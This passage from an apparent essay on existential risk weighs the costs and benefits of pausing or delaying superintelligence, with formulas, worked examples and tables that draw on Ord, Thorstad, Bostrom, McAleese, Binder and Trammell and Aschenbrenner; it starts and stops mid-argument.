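In the same model, developers who move their research computing into safety work learn about twice as fast during the pause. This raises the benefit of a month at the start to 0.255, but pausing still stops being worthwhile after 16.7 months. The result could change if more advanced AI made safety research much more productive, because a later pause would then achieve more.

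When a pause increases the risk, a longer future makes pausing a worse mistake. In a million-year future, lowering the chance of success by 0.001 percentage points does as much damage as arriving ten years late. The calculation that favours a risk-reducing pause therefore favours going ahead in this case.

### Adding up value over time

The formula also treats the value of the future as a sum over its years. Ord's framework depends on the same assumption, so it excludes some moral views, such as the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who will ever live. The framework also leaves out moral considerations that aren't about value, such as rights that nobody may violate even to increase total value.

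Some departures from this assumption favour a longer delay. If the first thousand years of flourishing matter most and each later year adds less than the one before, a delay removes the least important years from the end of a very long future, and the break-even delay is longer than in the table. Discounting has the opposite effect. At 3 per cent a year, one percentage point of safety would be worth a wait of only about four months.

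## Would a technologically mature civilisation really last for millions of years?

The shorter humanity's expected future, the less delay a given gain in safety will justify. The case for patience therefore requires some reason to think that a mature civilisation would, not just could, survive for much of the time that physics allows.

### The natural yardsticks

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) collect several estimates of how long humanity could last. If humanity survives as long as a typical mammal species, it has over 200,000 years left, based on figures from Barnosky and colleagues (2011), compared with about 5,000 years of recorded history so far. Wolf and Toon (2015) expect Earth to stay habitable for humans for about another billion years, and Adams and Laughlin (1999) expect ordinary stars to keep forming for trillions of years.

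Humanity's survival so far is also some evidence about the risk of natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), whom Greaves and MacAskill cite, infer from our species' first 200,000 years that humanity would last at least another 87,000 years on average if it faced only natural risks. If the natural extinction risk were higher than one in 87,000 per year, humanity would have had less than about a 10 per cent chance of surviving this long.

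The dangers that people create are harder to estimate. Greaves and MacAskill think that technology and geographical spread make humans harder to wipe out than other species, but they acknowledge that technology also creates new ways to go extinct. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and the natural risk at about one in ten thousand. If these estimates are roughly right, the length of the future depends almost entirely on whether people can control the dangers they create.

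### What a constant risk does to the future

Suppose a civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of ending in every century, even after it reaches technological maturity. It has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one century, 81 per cent for two, 35 per cent for ten and about half a per cent for fifty. The number of centuries it can expect to complete is the sum of these chances over all future centuries. If r is the risk per century, the sum is (1 − r)/r, which is nine in this case, or ten if we count the century in which the civilisation ends. It would make almost no difference whether the stars burned for another ten thousand years or another ten trillion, because the civilisation would almost certainly end long before they went out.

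To have an even chance of surviving a million years, a civilisation must keep its existential risk to about one in 14,000 per century. For a billion years, the risk must be about one in 14 million. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than many estimates of the risk today.

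Keeping the risk so low would also require every later generation to cooperate. If the target is one in a million per century, a single generation that runs a one-in-ten risk adds as much danger as 100,000 careful ones. Each generation would have to make sacrifices mainly for people who live much later, and could do little to punish successors who refused to do the same.

Thorstad's best-known argument, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), is that two beliefs often held together are in tension, though they seem to support each other: that existential risk is high, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in every century and someone halves it for this century only. The chance of surviving the century rises by ten percentage points. But survivors can expect only about five centuries in total, counting this one, because the risk then returns to 20 per cent.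 The expected gain is therefore half a century. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, halving it adds only five percentage points, but survivors can expect ten centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one expected century.

Larger efforts to reduce risk add little while the risk stays high. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century would add only five-ninths of a century to the expected future. Growth helps more. If the value of each century increased with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading steadily through space, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth about 60 centuries like the present one. But the value becomes very large only when later risk is small. At a constant risk of 0.2 per cent, the same proportional cut to this century's risk would be worth about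 75 million such centuries.

Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk does far more good than, say, fighting malaria. The case for patience rests on a weaker claim, because it compares two losses from the same future, one from delay and one from existential catastrophe. If existential risk stayed at 10 per cent per century, one percentage point of extra safety would still be worth about ten years of civilisation. That could justify a pause of several years, but not one of ten thousand.

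A civilisation might also dwindle without any catastrophe. Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average woman eventually has 1.66 children and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. That projection may be a poor guide to a world after an intelligence explosion. Thorstad notes that digital minds designed to value expansion could be far more likely than humans to fill the available space.

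### The time of perils

People who expect a long future usually deny that the risk will stay constant. According to the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is unusually high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Sagan thought that any civilisation might discover how to destroy itself before it learned restraint.

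Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in each of the next two centuries and 0.01 per cent per century from then on. Humanity has an 81 per cent chance of surviving those two centuries, after which it can expect to last about 10,000 more. Its expected future is therefore about 8,100 centuries (0.81 × 10,000), compared with ten if the risk stayed at 10 per cent.

This result is sensitive to both the length of the dangerous period and the risk that remains afterwards. The table shows the expected length of the future, in centuries, if the risk is 10 per cent per century until the danger passes.

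| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 40 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 810 | 350 | 14 |
| 0.01% | 8,100 | 3,500 | 60 |

The risk also has to stay low. If one in a hundred later centuries were as dangerous as the present one, the expected future in the bottom-left cell would fall from 8,100 centuries to about 740.

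Thorstad doubts that such a fall in risk is likely. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so their reasoning seems to suggest that the risk will rise. Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an earlier version of the argument. The later paper concludes more cautiously that the arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive.

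The assumption of a constant high risk also needs justification. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible with a risk of 10 per cent per century. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high today must believe that it has risen enormously, and it would be odd to assume that it could never change again.

### Would settling space make humanity safe?

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists his reasons, which include space settlement, defensive technology and AI that reliably does what people want.

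Settling other planets would help because a disaster on one planet could not kill people on another. It is probably feasible in the long run. Nick Beckstead, in a review for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found no book or scientific paper arguing that it was impossible in principle. If ten settlements each had an independent 10 per cent chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. But some dangers could strike every settlement at once. A 0.1 per cent risk per century of losing them all together would limit the expected future to at most about 100,000 years, however many settlements there were.

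Thorstad thinks the shared dangers are the ones that matter. Settlement protects well against asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up very little of the total risk on Ord's estimates. An engineered disease could travel by spacecraft, and an AI that had taken control of Earth would be unlikely to spare a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for an attack, but Thorstad expects spreading that far to take many thousands of years, which is too slow to keep the dangerous period short.

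Matthew Rendall (2024) replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that not every settlement has to survive. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, and might refuse all communication to protect themselves from hostile AI or dangerous ideas. If there were enough settlements, the survival of a small minority could still give humanity a very long future. A commenter objected that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, so an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably attack isolated colonies too. Rendall's argument is stronger for settlements around distant stars than for those in the solar system, so it has little bearing on the next few centuries.

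Settlement could even increase the danger. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* considers disasters that might spread across a galaxy, such as self-replicating weapons or vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. If any settlement could start such a disaster, the risk would grow with the number of settlements. For example, if a million settled star systems each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting one, the chance of at least one such disaster in a century would be about 63 per cent.

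It is uncertain whether galaxy-wide disasters are possible. The essay gives vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance of being real, which is a personal guess, and assumes that attackers would have the advantage over defenders. Rendall notes that most scholars who study this balance on Earth think it tends to favour defence. If such disasters are possible, they give a reason for delay after an intelligence explosion, because a civilisation would need to establish a way to prevent them before its settlements spread too far apart to govern.

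### Would defensive technology keep up?

Shulman expects cheap detection, physical barriers and sterilisation to protect people from biological attack. Local manufacturing could let a damaged economy recover without worldwide supply chains. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that a rational society would spend a growing share of its resources on safety as it became richer, because extra consumption would matter less to people and staying alive would matter more.

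Thorstad raises several difficulties. Defensive technologies can create dangers of their own. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such machines could increase the risk. Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the most worrying threats, such as AI and engineered diseases, come from technological progress. Safety also benefits the whole world, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

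Better international cooperation would help with this last problem, but perhaps not enough. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population that considers only its own citizens ignores 95 per cent of the people at risk. Thorstad reasons that a united world would therefore value safety at most twenty times as much as such a country does. Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent per century is a thousandfold reduction. A twentyfold increase in concern could conceivably reduce risk by more than twentyfold if safety took few resources, but someone would have to show that it does.

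### Could AI end the dangerous period?

The most direct route from an intelligence explosion to a long future is AI that protects humanity from other threats. Shulman suggests that AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. This would be a form of lock-in, and could preserve bad policies as effectively as good ones. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in *High risk, low reward* because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. That is a large omission for anyone applying the argument to superintelligence.

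Humanity has to survive the transition only once, so later centuries would not carry that part of today's risk. Ord attributed about ten percentage points of the one-in-six total to AI, and most of the rest to engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers. If only the risk from AI disappeared, a risk of about 8 or 9 per cent per century would remain, and the expected future would be only about eleven centuries. For civilisation to last millions of years, superintelligence would have to suppress the other dangers too, and keep doing so without a serious failure.

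For a civilisation to last millions of years, several things must go right, and the chance that they all do depends on how much success in one makes success in the others more likely. If there were five independent conditions, each with a 50 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be only about 3 per cent. But an AI that was capable and trustworthy enough to stop engineered pandemics might well be able to stop other threats too, so the overall chance could be much higher.

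If this route works, the long future begins with superintelligence rather than at a later stage of technological maturity. Delaying the intelligence explosion would then prolong the dangerous period, while a delay after it could be relatively safe.

### Small chances of very long futures

Nobody knows how dangerous the world will be after technological maturity. Averaging over the possibilities tends to give a long expected future, even if the future is short in most of them. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the risk of civilisation ending will stay at 10 per cent per century, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will immediately fall to one in a million per century. The first possibility adds about nine centuries to the expected future, and the second adds about 10,000 centuries.

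Greaves and MacAskill make the same point about population. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But a future with a trillion people per century for 100 million years would contain 10,000 times as many people as one with ten billion per century for a million years. Even a 1 per cent chance of the larger future instead of the smaller one therefore raises the expected number about a hundredfold.

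For this reason, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that Thorstad would have to show that a long, safe future is vanishingly unlikely, not merely unproven. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) similarly argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that if the future could contain 10⁵² people, a correction that removes a few zeros still leaves an enormous number.

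Thorstad responds in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, that one can invent any number of scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a dictator who tortures everyone for ages, and they cannot all have a 1 per cent chance of coming true. The version of the time of perils hypothesis that gives the largest values makes several strong claims together. It holds that risk is very high now, will fall within a few centuries by a factor of ten thousand or more, and will then stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad wants evidence for this combination before giving it even a small probability. An argument that relies on a 1 per cent chance for each of three independent claims has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right about all of them.

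In a comment on the post, Chappell objects that people reasonably disagree about which claims need special evidence. Being nearly certain that humanity will never become safe seems to Chappell the more extreme position. This is a fair reply to anyone who puts the probability of humanity becoming safe close to zero, but it does not settle whether that probability is 10 per cent or one in 100,000, and the expected length of the future varies in proportion to it.

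Other critics accept the probabilities but say it is fanatical to let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a near-certain good, and that people should ignore chances below some threshold. The mathematicians Condorcet and Borel suggested thresholds of around one in 100,000 and one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested about one in two quadrillion. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people sensibly wear seat belts against risks of about one in a million, and that society has a better than one-in-a-million chance of affecting the far future.

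The dispute matters less for a short pause than for a very long one. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that humanity has 10,000 years left and a 1 per cent chance that it has a billion. The expected future is about ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 100,000 years. Someone who ignored the 1 per cent chance would accept a delay of only about 100 years. Someone who counted it and someone who ignored it would both accept a ten-year pause that reduced the risk by one percentage point. They would disagree if the pause reduced it by only a thousandth of a percentage point, because the case for waiting would depend on the unlikely billion-year future.

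### If only 10,000 years remain

A decade is 0.1 per cent of a 10,000-year future, so a ten-year pause would have to reduce existential risk by about a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. Some safety measures could plausibly achieve that, but a tiny improvement would no longer be enough.

These figures assume that humanity will end on a fixed date. The future may instead be short because civilisation faces a constant extinction risk of, say, one in 10,000 per year. If that risk begins only at maturity, a civilisation that matures ten years late can still expect to last 10,000 years afterwards. If the same risk also applies during the wait, the delay reduces the expected length of the mature future by 0.1 per cent, and by more if the waiting years are more dangerous than the later ones.

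The case for long deliberation after an intelligence explosion is much weaker if the future is short. If a civilisation had a billion years left, it could spend a thousand of them deciding what to do and lose only a millionth of its future. If it had 10,000 years left, the same deliberation would take up a tenth of them, and the decision would have to make the remaining years about 11 per cent better to compensate.

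## How dangerous is the waiting period itself?

A civilisation that postpones superintelligence may end before developing it. On the impersonal view, this risk matters far more than the galaxies that delay puts out of reach. If the chance of existential catastrophe during the wait is 0.1 per cent a year, each year of delay removes a thousandth of the future's expected value. The expansion of space removes about one part in five billion a year, five million times less.

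### Risks that build up and risks that come once

Background risk builds up while people wait, but they face transition risk only once, when superintelligence arrives. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes transition risk as a sudden spike. Total risk then stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people want, can prevent later catastrophes.

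A family that lives below an unstable hillside and can leave only by wading across a flooded river faces both kinds of risk. The river drops a little every day, but the hillside could give way on any night. They should cross once waiting another day would add more danger from the hillside than it would remove from the crossing.

### The best time to stop waiting

Let h be the background hazard rate, p₀ the transition risk of launching superintelligence today, and r the rate at which safety progress lowers that risk. After t years, humanity has a chance e^(−ht) of having survived the wait, and the transition risk has fallen to p = p₀e^(−rt). The chance of arriving safely is therefore

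e^(−ht)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))

Another year of waiting lowers the transition risk by about rp. It also loses a fraction h of the current chance of success, which is 1 − p. The best time to go ahead is when the gain and the loss are equal, so that rp = h(1 − p), or

p/(1 − p) = h/r

The best wait is therefore (1/r) × ln[p₀(h + r)/h] years. If the transition risk is already below the level in the rule, waiting only makes things worse.

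Suppose that launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk and that safety work lowers this risk by 10 per cent a year (r). If the background risk (h) is 0.1 per cent a year, h/r is 0.01, so humanity should wait until the transition risk falls to about 1 per cent, which takes about 30 years. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, humanity should wait only eight years and accept a transition risk of about 9 per cent.

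| Background risk per year | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of arriving safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 53 years | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 0.3% | 19 years | 3% | 92% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 2.5% | None | 20% | 80% |

Launching today would give an 80 per cent chance in every row, so waiting adds 16 percentage points when the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year but only four when it is 1 per cent.

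The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent, it peaks at about 80 years, when safety work lowers the transition risk by a little over 1 per cent a year. If the rate is 50 per cent a year, the best wait is nine years. If it is below 0.4 per cent, waiting reduces the transition risk too little to be worth the danger. Bostrom also finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch on the person-affecting view.

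We can include the loss of galaxies by adding one part in five billion to h, which shortens the 30-year wait by about a minute. If we instead assume that the future ends on a fixed date a million years from now, the lost years shorten the wait by less than four days. Background risk has a much larger effect. In the earlier example of a 10 per cent transition risk that halves every ten years, the best wait was about 230 years for a future lasting a billion years. A background risk of 0.1 per cent a year reduces that wait to 28 years.

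### Binder's model and self-interested actors

In a model Binder published in 2021, as Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The model does not assume a particular rate of safety improvement, so it also covers uneven progress. In that case the two may be equal at more than one date, and a wait that looks harmful for the next few years may prove beneficial later.

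If the background risk never falls below some minimum, Binder's model implies that humanity should eventually launch superintelligence, no matter how dangerous it is. A civilisation that waited forever would certainly perish, and even a 1 per cent chance of success is better than none. This conclusion assumes that every success is equally good and every failure is equivalent to extinction, so someone who fears outcomes worse than extinction could reject it.

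Binder also considers who makes the decision. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war may face a hazard of 1 per cent a year, even if humanity as a whole faces only 0.1 per cent. With safety improving by 10 per cent a year, that government would accept a transition risk of 9 per cent, while humanity would do better to wait until it was 1 per cent. Better safety techniques could therefore backfire. If a new technique cut the transition risk from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, the government would go ahead immediately, although further work could have made the transition much safer.

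### How large is the background risk?

Natural dangers are the easiest to estimate. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives the limit mentioned earlier, one in 87,000 a year, from our species' survival for 200,000 years. It concludes that a risk above one in 14,000 a year is almost impossible. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, which suggests the risk is below one in 870,000 a year.

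People can only observe a history in which their ancestors survived, which might bias estimates of risk based on that history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by supposing that early humans needed some unlikely development, such as language, before anyone could study fossils. In a very dangerous world, most of the few lineages that got that far would have done so quickly, and their scientists would find a short history. Our long history is therefore still evidence of low risk. In their simplest version of this test, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes large only if the development was almost certain to take nearly 200,000 years.

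If natural dangers were the only background risk, the best wait in the example would be about a century. But survival in the distant past is no evidence that the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases is low. McAleese uses Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* for these risks. The last column below spreads each estimate evenly over the century.

| Danger, excluding AI | Existential risk this century | Average per year |
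|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.02% |

The total is about 0.09 per cent a year, which would make the best wait in the example about 31 years.

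These figures are one person's judgements, and Ord warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Well over half of the total comes from the unforeseen risks and the last row, which combines possibilities as different as permanent tyranny, nanotechnology and microbes brought back from other planets.

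The best wait depends only weakly on h. If h were three times as high, the best wait would fall from 31 years to about 20, and if h were a third as high, it would rise to about 42. A tenfold error would matter more. The best wait would be about nine years if h were ten times as high and about 54 years if h were a tenth as high.

#### Nuclear war

In 2024, Ord updated his book's estimates in *The Precipice Revisited* and concluded that nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in two years. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had also left the field.

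Ord knew of no scientifically established way for a nuclear war with existing arsenals to cause human extinction, and no convincing account of how it could end civilisation permanently. The main danger of a nuclear war during a pause might be the harm it does to the transition. McAleese points out that war or worsening relations between great powers could make cooperation on AI much harder. In the formula, this would appear as a higher transition risk or slower safety progress.

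#### Engineered pandemics

The evidence on pandemics is mixed. Before Covid, vaccines usually took many years to develop, but several Covid vaccines were ready within a year. Ord also expects protection from cleaner indoor air and from genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens. But scientists still make pathogens more dangerous to study them, and AI models could help more people learn to produce biological weapons.

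According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI capabilities would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. This is weak evidence about existential risk, because it records opinions and because almost any epidemic would leave civilisation intact. But if Ord's figure for engineered pandemics also rose fivefold, the total background risk would be about 0.22 per cent a year, and the best wait would fall from 31 years to 22.

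### Would superintelligence remove the other dangers?

Some of the dangers in the table do not build up steadily. McAleese separates the steady dangers, such as asteroids, climate change and nuclear war, from those that will come with new technologies, such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology. The two groups have very different implications for delay.

The steady dangers add up to about 0.003 per cent a year. McAleese guesses that superintelligence would have carried a 50 per cent existential risk if it had arrived in 2022, and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. If both guesses are right, a year of delay prevents about 300 times as much risk as the steady dangers add. McAleese concludes that if the steady dangers were the only other ones, humanity could wait a thousand years without a significant build-up of risk, although they would add up to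 about 3 per cent by then.

The dangers from other new technologies add up to about 8 per cent over the century, close to Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for AI. This gives a reason to develop superintelligence first. If it comes first, humanity faces the 10 per cent risk from AI, but an aligned AI can then help manage the other technologies. If it comes last, humanity faces both risks, which combine to about 17 per cent. Waiting would therefore reduce total risk only if it lowered the risk from AI from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

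McAleese mainly objects to developing superintelligence first because it leaves less time for safety research, which could cancel out the benefit. If a dangerous technology is twenty years away, a ten-year delay adds none of its risk, but a thirty-year delay adds all of it. Spread evenly over the century, these risks come to roughly 0.09 per cent a year, about a tenth of McAleese's estimate of how much a year of safety research reduces risk. Delay would therefore reduce total risk at first, but would stop doing so if safety research slowed down enough.

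The argument for speed also depends on superintelligence preventing more dangers than it creates. If an intelligence explosion compressed a century of progress into a decade, engineered diseases and nanotechnology would also arrive sooner. Only dangers that superintelligence would remove are a reason to hurry. In the example with a background risk of 1 per cent a year, suppose that superintelligence would remove only half of that risk. Humanity would face the other half whether it waited or not, so the wait that gave the best chance of long-term survival would be about 14 years instead of eight.

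Slowing the other dangerous technologies as well as AI would avoid much of the conflict. McAleese favours this but acknowledges that it would take a great deal of international coordination. Without that coordination, a delay of a few years might still reduce total risk, but a delay of several centuries probably would not.

### Does faster growth make humanity safer?

Economists have made an argument for speed that does not rely on superintelligence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises it as a trade-off in which faster growth makes each year more dangerous but reduces the number of years humanity spends in danger.

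Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with the case in which the danger depends only on the level of technology, so passing through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the risk of doing so. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. Going faster would improve the chance of survival if progress eventually led to safety, but if it never did, catastrophe would be inevitable at any speed.

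They give a reason to expect safety by developing Aschenbrenner's earlier argument that societies spend more on reducing risk as they become richer. The hazard rate rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern some economists find in pollution. Aschenbrenner warned in the original paper that catastrophe might still be unavoidable if a larger economy was much more dangerous and research quickly became less productive.

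In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, today's hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year, it begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and standing still for ten years would lower it by about as much. If safety work reduced a 20 per cent transition risk by a tenth each year, the risk would be about 7 per cent after ten years. If a pause in AI could achieve anything like that, the gain would be many times greater than the loss from slower growth.

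If the halt were permanent, however, and the hazard stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have only an even chance of surviving another 700 years and would eventually perish.

The argument for growth also assumes that safety improves faster when other technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective policies and tools improve only with the passage of time, however fast other technology advances. In that case, humanity has some chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly enough, but no chance if it grows faster. Supporters of an AI pause fear something similar, since they think AI is advancing faster than the research needed to control it.

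In the abstract of a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". That rate may still be lower than the current one, so the conclusion doesn't necessarily rule out a slowdown, though some readers have taken it that way. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post about the paper, infers that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. But according to a passage that 2PM quotes from the paper, faster growth increases transition risk if running several dangerous experiments at once is disproportionately riskier than running them one at a time.

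Critics also doubt that richer societies would choose safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the original paper, argues that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that becoming rich does not remove this fear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

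Another comment, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggests that the argument may fail if advanced AI creates a very high peak of risk, and that people could spend more on safety to lower the peak instead of hurrying past it. Whether that works depends on how far extra spending and time can reduce the risk. If they can reduce it very little, a delay only postpones the peak.

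### When AI itself raises the background risk

All the estimates in the table leave out AI, but AI systems short of superintelligence may be dangerous during the wait. Bostrom writes that they could spread the ability to make biological weapons, control swarms of armed drones, disrupt politics, or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a war. They could also speed up medical progress, but new treatments need long clinical trials. Bostrom therefore thinks that if death rates change sharply just before superintelligence, they are more likely to rise than to fall.

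*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the two kinds of risk to AI development. Running a model creates danger every month because the model has more chances to escape human control or cause harm. Training a stronger model creates danger with each advance. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds to the danger from running models without reducing the danger from training them, unless researchers use the extra time for safety work. A complete pause in training stops the danger from training for as long as it lasts, but the danger from running existing models continues.

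The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the existential risk from each leading company to, for example, 1 per cent a month. A company that ran at this limit for a year would create a risk of about 11 per cent, more than a hundred times the yearly total in the table. The limit doesn't measure the danger from current models, but it suggests how much higher the background risk might be just before an intelligence explosion than it was when Ord made the estimates in *The Precipice*.

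Safety research might speed up at the same time. Bostrom expects especially fast progress once researchers can study the system they intend to launch, instead of weaker predecessors. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety halves the danger every 2.9 months. At that rate, the best wait would be about seven months, given a background risk of 12 per cent a year and an initial transition risk of 20 per cent. If safety improved by only 10 per cent a year and the background risk stayed the same, launching immediately would be best, even with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

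Nobody knows which of these rates is more accurate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* takes its rate from the AI Futures Project's judgements and points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

The calculation also treats the danger from existing AI as fixed, but people could reduce it. They could withdraw the most dangerous models, restrict who may use them, or protect them better against theft. A pause with these measures could last longer than one that left every model in use. Starting the pause before dangerous models existed would also keep the background risk low, but researchers would have to work without the systems they most needed to study.

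The background risk during a delay after an intelligence explosion depends on how well the explosion went. If an aligned superintelligence had reduced the risk to one in a million a year, a thousand years of deliberation would reduce the future's expected value by about 0.1 per cent. If rival powers each had a superintelligence and the risk were 1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century of deliberation.

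## What does delay cost the people alive today?

Background risk threatens civilisation as a whole, but it is far more common for people to die individually, from old age, disease and accidents. These deaths are the main harm of waiting for superintelligence on the person-affecting view, but they barely affect how long humanity should wait on the impersonal view, because civilisation carries on without the people who die.

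Bostrom discussed this cost in the last part of the 2003 paper. If nobody then alive could live long enough to benefit from space settlement, human extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. Bostrom considered this loss comparable in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who cares only about existing people would therefore treat existential risk as one very important problem among several.

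He added, however, that some of those people might live long enough, because scientists might learn to reverse ageing. Forecasts of technology are so unreliable that he saw no justification for putting the chance below about 1 per cent. Each survivor could gain billions of years of experience, so even a 1 per cent chance might be enormously valuable. People alive today would lose that chance if humanity went extinct or if they died of old age before the cure arrived, so he thought the person-affecting view requires a balance between speed and safety. The 2003 paper did not calculate where that balance lies.

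### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom attempts that calculation in a 2026 working paper. He compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because refusing to build superintelligence would not make anyone safe. Without surgery, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient at once or add many healthy years. The right time to operate depends partly on how fast the disease is progressing and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

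The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality: about 170,000 people die each day. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

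The paper considers only the interests of existing people. It also leaves out what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for the rest of their lives. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

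If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk up to 97 per cent. The limit depends on how much longer and better life would become:

| Life expectancy after success | Life no better than now | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

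Bostrom also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that the model made a 97 per cent risk acceptable. Bostrom replied that this description could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that the average person would expect to live longer. It doesn't account for how the benefits are distributed, and it assumes that a person's thousandth year is worth as much to them as their fiftieth.

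The same reader pointed out that a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies scores the same in the calculation as a plan to kill 97 per cent of people for certain and give the rest 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. Bostrom answered that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are the same, and that the plan would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. His answer is reasonable, but it relies on moral considerations that are not in the model.

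### How long should people alive today wait?

In practice, humanity could also launch later, after more work on safety. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). As before, p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work lowers it. If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining life is

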